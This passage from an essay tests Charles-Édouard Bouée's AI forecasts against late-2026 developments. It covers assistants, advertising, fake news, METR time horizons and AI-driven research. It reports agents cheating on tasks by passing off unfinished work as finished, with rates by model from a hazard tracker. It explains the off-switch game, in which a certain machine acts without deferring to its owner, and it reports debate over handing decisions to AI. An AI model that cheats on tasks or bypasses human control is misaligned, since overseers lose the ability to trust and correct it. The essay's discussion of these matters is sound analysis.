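None of this restrains the machines, but other people have proposed measures that aim to. The French physician and essayist Laurent Alexandre, interviewed in *Les politiques sont perdus face à l'IA*, thinks AI might govern better than politicians do but that giving it power would be extremely dangerous. He suggests forbidding it to improve itself without supervision or to make decisions without human permission. The first rule is meant to prevent Good's intelligence explosion, and the second to prevent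 the handover of decisions. Boursorama's *On perd le contrôle, met en garde le pionnier de l'IA* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, told the news agency AFP in September that humanity is losing control of AI, and called for safeguards. Rules of this kind would do little unless someone also knows how to build a superintelligence that obeys them.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues, asks when a machine would have reason to let its owner switch it off. Suppose a machine is considering an action that is equally likely to be worth 10 or −8 to its owner. If it goes ahead, the average result is 1. If it waits for the owner, who knows which case it is and will stop the harmful one, the average is 5. A machine that aims to do what its owner wants, but is unsure what that is, therefore does better by leaving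 the owner in charge. This result depends on the owner judging well and the machine being unsure. If the machine is certain that the action is worth 10, it has no reason to wait, and if it is wrong, it will do the harm before anyone can object.

Bouée's augmented intelligence "knows our tastes perfectly well". He meant this as a selling point, but in the off-switch model, a machine that is certain of its owner's preferences has no reason to check with its owner before acting.

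## How does 2026 compare with what Bouée expected?

The title of Lucie's 2026 chapter, "The Golden Age", is too vague to test. Bouée's essays and talks from 2017 to 2019 are more useful because he made forecasts in his own name and usually gave a date. He tended to look ten years ahead, so most of them can't be checked until around 2028. An interview in La Tribune, listed in MDWiki's *Charles-Édouard Bouée*, was headlined "L'intelligence artificielle va être un énorme tsunami" ("Artificial intelligence is going to be an enormous tsunami"), but the headline gives no date.

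| Forecast | Made | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal AI in daily use | 2018 | About 2028 | Open: assistants are everywhere, but their owners don't control them |
| Buyers and sellers bypass platforms | 2017, 2018 | About 2028 | Open, with little sign of it |
| Advertising matters less | 2018 | About 2028 | Open, but revenue has risen steeply |
| End of fake news | 2018 | About 2028 | Open |
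| Newcomers build portable AI, not the platforms | 2018 | About 2028 | Open, with mixed evidence |
| Next major AI company is Chinese or European | 2018 | No date | Wrong |

### Personal AI

In his early 2018 column for Roland Berger's magazine, Bouée wrote that the AI revolution would happen once millions of people had access to AI, which he expected within ten years. By that standard he was right with years to spare, and AI has spread about as widely as he hoped. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) gives a total of 1.2 billion weekly users, most of whom presumably use ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (October 2026) reports that Google's Gemini app has passed a billion monthly users. The two figures can't be added together because many people use both, and neither counts daily users.

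Bouée described an ad-free AI controlled by its owner, but ChatGPT and Gemini run on their makers' computers, and the makers can change or withdraw them. Subscribers pay something like the monthly fee he suggested, but early in 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements on its free and cheapest American plans. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, is a closer match because the data can stay in the house. But the best of these models are some months behind the leading ones, and the largest need hardware that few households own.

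In May 2019, Bouée predicted that "augmented workers" with their own portable AI would appear in ten years, or in 2029. Programmers are the clearest early case. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026) cites Anthropic's report that its AI model, Claude, wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, while its engineers increasingly direct and review the work. Whether those engineers are augmented or partly replaced depends on how many of them the company will need in 2029.

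The benefits of AI that Bouée called indisputable are further along in some areas than in others. Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles, by the company's own analysis, which Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, but that is a tiny share of all driving, so the "drastic reduction" in road accidents that Bouée promised hasn't happened yet.

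### Platforms and advertising

In forecasting that platforms would disappear, Bouée assumed that personal AIs would deal with sellers directly and ignore advertisements. He told The Innovator that most intermediaries between companies and their customers would disappear "tomorrow". Roland Berger's *How AI is disrupting business* (2017) reprints the interview under the date 29 June. According to INSEAD, he said in a talk there the following January that the change would take a decade and that people would then use screens only for entertainment. In Shanghai later that year, he went further and said he believed most existing companies would be gone in ten years.

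Advertising has grown instead. According to the companies' annual results, Google's advertising revenue rose from about $95 billion in 2017 to about $295 billion in 2025, and that of Facebook's owner, Meta, rose from about $40 billion to about $196 billion. In Shanghai, Bouée said Facebook took 90% of its revenue from advertising, to show how exposed it was. The true share was nearer 98%, and it is about the same today. His prediction has two years left, and revenue would have to collapse in that time for it to come true.

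The advertising business, which Bouée expected AI to destroy, has also been one of AI's largest sources of money so far. Fortune (October 2026), in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...*, put planned capital spending for 2026 at up to $205 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent, and up to $145 billion for Meta.

His mechanism could still work later, because most people haven't yet let an AI shop for them unattended. But sellers would then have a strong reason to pay for the AI's attention instead of the owner's. FW.MEDIA's *WANIWANI lève 8 millions de dollars* (2026), on a start-up that raised $8 million in June, describes AI agents as opening a new battle over intermediation, after the one over price-comparison sites. Investors in such a company are betting on new middlemen, whereas Bouée expected buyers and sellers to deal directly.

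### Fake news

In November 2018, Bouée forecast for Roland Berger that fake news would end. Whether it does depends on how well AI checks sources. There is some evidence that AI can correct false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had about 2,200 Americans talk to a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

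The checking has been less reliable. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists judge around 3,000 answers that four leading assistants gave to questions about the news. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and serious sourcing faults in 31%. Models have improved a lot in the fourteen months since, so the current rates may be much lower. But better models also make better forgeries, and even a perfect checker won't help people who don't want to check. Bouée's forecast that "the days of 'fake news' will be over" therefore looks like the least likely of his forecasts to come true by 2028, even if the tool he described arrives on time.

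### Who built it, and where

Bouée doubted that the platforms would build portable AI, and compared them to Microsoft, which had refused to give its software away on phones. He also saw history as a series of waves, each displacing the winners of the last: IBM and Microsoft in 1984, the mobile operators around 2004, then the internet giants. The pattern was already weak when he described it, since Microsoft was again one of the most valuable companies in the world.

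The evidence on newcomers is mixed. OpenAI, which had no search engine or social network to protect, released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google's researchers had invented the underlying type of neural network in 2017, but the company was still keeping its own chatbot from the public, hesitating as Bouée had predicted. OpenAI also began with almost no consumer data, which supports his view that old data would not protect the platforms. But Google recovered and now has its billion users. It did so with an assistant that leaves its advertising business intact, so Bouée's narrower claim that no platform would sell a device designed to destroy that business still holds.

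The companies he named as promising outsiders did much less well. Sonos bought the French company Snips in 2019, ServiceNow bought Canada's Element AI in 2020, and the American company Sentient sold its technology and closed. China's SenseTime floated in Hong Kong in 2021, but neither it nor Germany's Arago is among today's leaders. Bouée had ties to two of the five. He told the Shanghai audience that SenseTime was a client and a good friend, and he later founded an AI investment and advisory business, Artificial Intelligence Quartermaster, with Sentient's co-founder Antoine Blondeau.

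Bouée also used SenseTime as his example when he forecast in Shanghai that the next very important "unicorn", a start-up worth at least a billion dollars, would certainly come from China or Europe, not the United States. A year earlier he had made a safer claim to The Innovator, that the winners could come from Europe, Asia or the United States. The Shanghai forecast was wrong. In November 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked models from Anthropic and OpenAI, both based in San Francisco, first and second (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*). Google, the third of the leading developers, is also American, although its AI laboratory, DeepMind, began in London before Google bought it in 2014.

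Bouée ended his 2018 column by declaring the race for the next trillion-dollar company open. Anthropic, founded in 2021, was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026).

Bouée's "unicorn" forecast was plainly about who would lead. Taken literally, it could be counted as correct, since France's Mistral, founded in 2023, is worth many billions, and the best open-weight models are Chinese. But that reading makes the forecast too easy to meet, because it requires only a billion-dollar company somewhere in China or Europe.

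Bouée had counted Europe's lack of digital giants as good news, but it also meant that no European company had tens of billions of dollars a year to spend on data centres. At a Paris summit this week, President Macron was still urging Europe to speed up in the global AI competition, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Adopt AI 2026* (2026).

### What Bouée has said since

Bouée may have changed his mind about the platforms as early as 2020. That year he published *L'ère des nouveaux Titans* ("The age of the new Titans"), and an article from the time on Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon ran under a headline about why the financial system creates titans. He might have chosen another title if he still expected these companies to vanish within eight years, though the title doesn't rule out that he expected them to fall.

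He was also gloomier about work by then. Russell and Bouée (2020) warned in *The secret to designing a positive future with AI?* that AI, left unchecked, could leave most people with no economically valuable role. They wrote that even the future that optimistic economists imagine might resemble a cruise ship on which humans are merely passengers. This is much closer to the fall of an empire than anything in his 2018 essays, and it weakens the suggestion that his gloom was only a literary device.

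They cited a McKinsey estimate of 400 to 800 million jobs lost worldwide by 2030. Nothing on that scale has happened so far. American unemployment was 4.0% in November, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies have blamed on AI since May 2023. Companies can also cut jobs by not hiring, which layoff counts don't include.

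A search found no essay or interview in which Bouée discusses AI after the release of ChatGPT. The RAISE Summit's programme lists him on a panel about generative AI in business on 8 April 2024 but does not record his remarks. His career shows a continued interest in AI. IPEM's *Charles-Edouard Boue*, a speaker biography, describes him as co-founder of Adagia Partners, a private equity firm with €1.1 billion under management that uses AI to raise the value of the companies it buys. This work does not show what he now expects to happen in 2038, since an investor with any view could profit from it.

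### Is 2038 too late?

Vinge and Kurzweil had no good record of machine ability to extrapolate from. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, has since built one, though it is short. METR gives the same tasks to AI models and skilled people, times the people, and works out the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however quickly the model works.

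In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. METR found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold each year, whereas computing power that doubles every eighteen months grows by less than 60% a year. If the pace held, the horizon would reach a working month of 167 hours in about ten months and a working year of 2,000 hours in the autumn of 2028, a decade before Lucie's Singularity.

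The extrapolation is fragile because METR's tasks are mostly in software and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers. A year's work in most jobs involves other people, unclear aims and mistakes that nobody notices for months. Succeeding half the time would also be unacceptable in most jobs. METR does find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, but it can't measure that progress as well.

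In Lucie's first chapter, Logic Theorist proved theorems that Russell and Whitehead had already proved. By contrast, on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach, but he said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", and machines have already passed nearly everyone on this kind of problem.

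Forecasters disagree about how soon the rest will follow. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. It gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would be superintelligence ten years ahead of Lucie's date of 2038. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Full automation is a somewhat different milestone from superintelligence, but on this estimate 2038 is still a reasonable guess.

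Much of the gap depends on whether Good's loop has begun, with AI speeding up the research that produces better AI. The AI Futures Project's main evidence is an estimate that this is already happening at Anthropic. The company estimated in September that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. But Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), and about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. A month later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). These accounts are hard to reconcile, and all come from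 companies assessing themselves.

Even a working loop may run slowly, because cleverer researchers still need chips and have to wait for experiments to finish. Still, the recent record favours the earlier dates. Benjamin Todd (October 2026) scored eighteen months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that even the AI experts had underestimated the pace of progress. The year 2038, which a reader in 2017 could have thought alarmingly soon, is now one of the later dates under serious discussion.

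### Who makes the decisions?

One question in the publisher's summary, as Bayshore Books prints it, is how autonomous smart systems will be. They are now autonomous enough that testers measure how often they break the rules. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan (December 2026), recorded how often AI agents cheated on tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

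Cheating on a task falls far short of seizing power, and the range of rates suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce it. But the figures are evidence against calling AI "just another tool", since a flint can't pass off unfinished work as finished. If ordinary work resembled the tests, even the lowest rate would mean about one act of cheating in every 125 tasks, and a busy company may soon give its agents thousands of tasks a day.

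Some Anthropic employees think humanity will choose to hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should, according to Axios's *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (November 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, spoke in favour of keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026). Axios stood by its report. These companies compete for the same customers, so what each implies about the others should be treated with some caution.

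On 30 November Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman went further and said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that they proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise those limits only after showing adequate safeguards. Bouée had told his Shanghai audience that people never stop a technology. This was a proposal rather than an agreement, but the people with most to gain from continuing were discussing terms on which they might stop.

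Amodei distinguished AI that governs society, which he rejects, from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Many important decisions fall between the two, including who gets a loan, which patient a hospital treats first and which building an air force bombs. In the war on Iran that began in February, a targeting system built by the software company Palantir helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). That is about one every 86 seconds. Officers may have approved some targets well beforehand, and Amodei has said a human makes the final decision, but at that rate the human has little time to disagree with the system.
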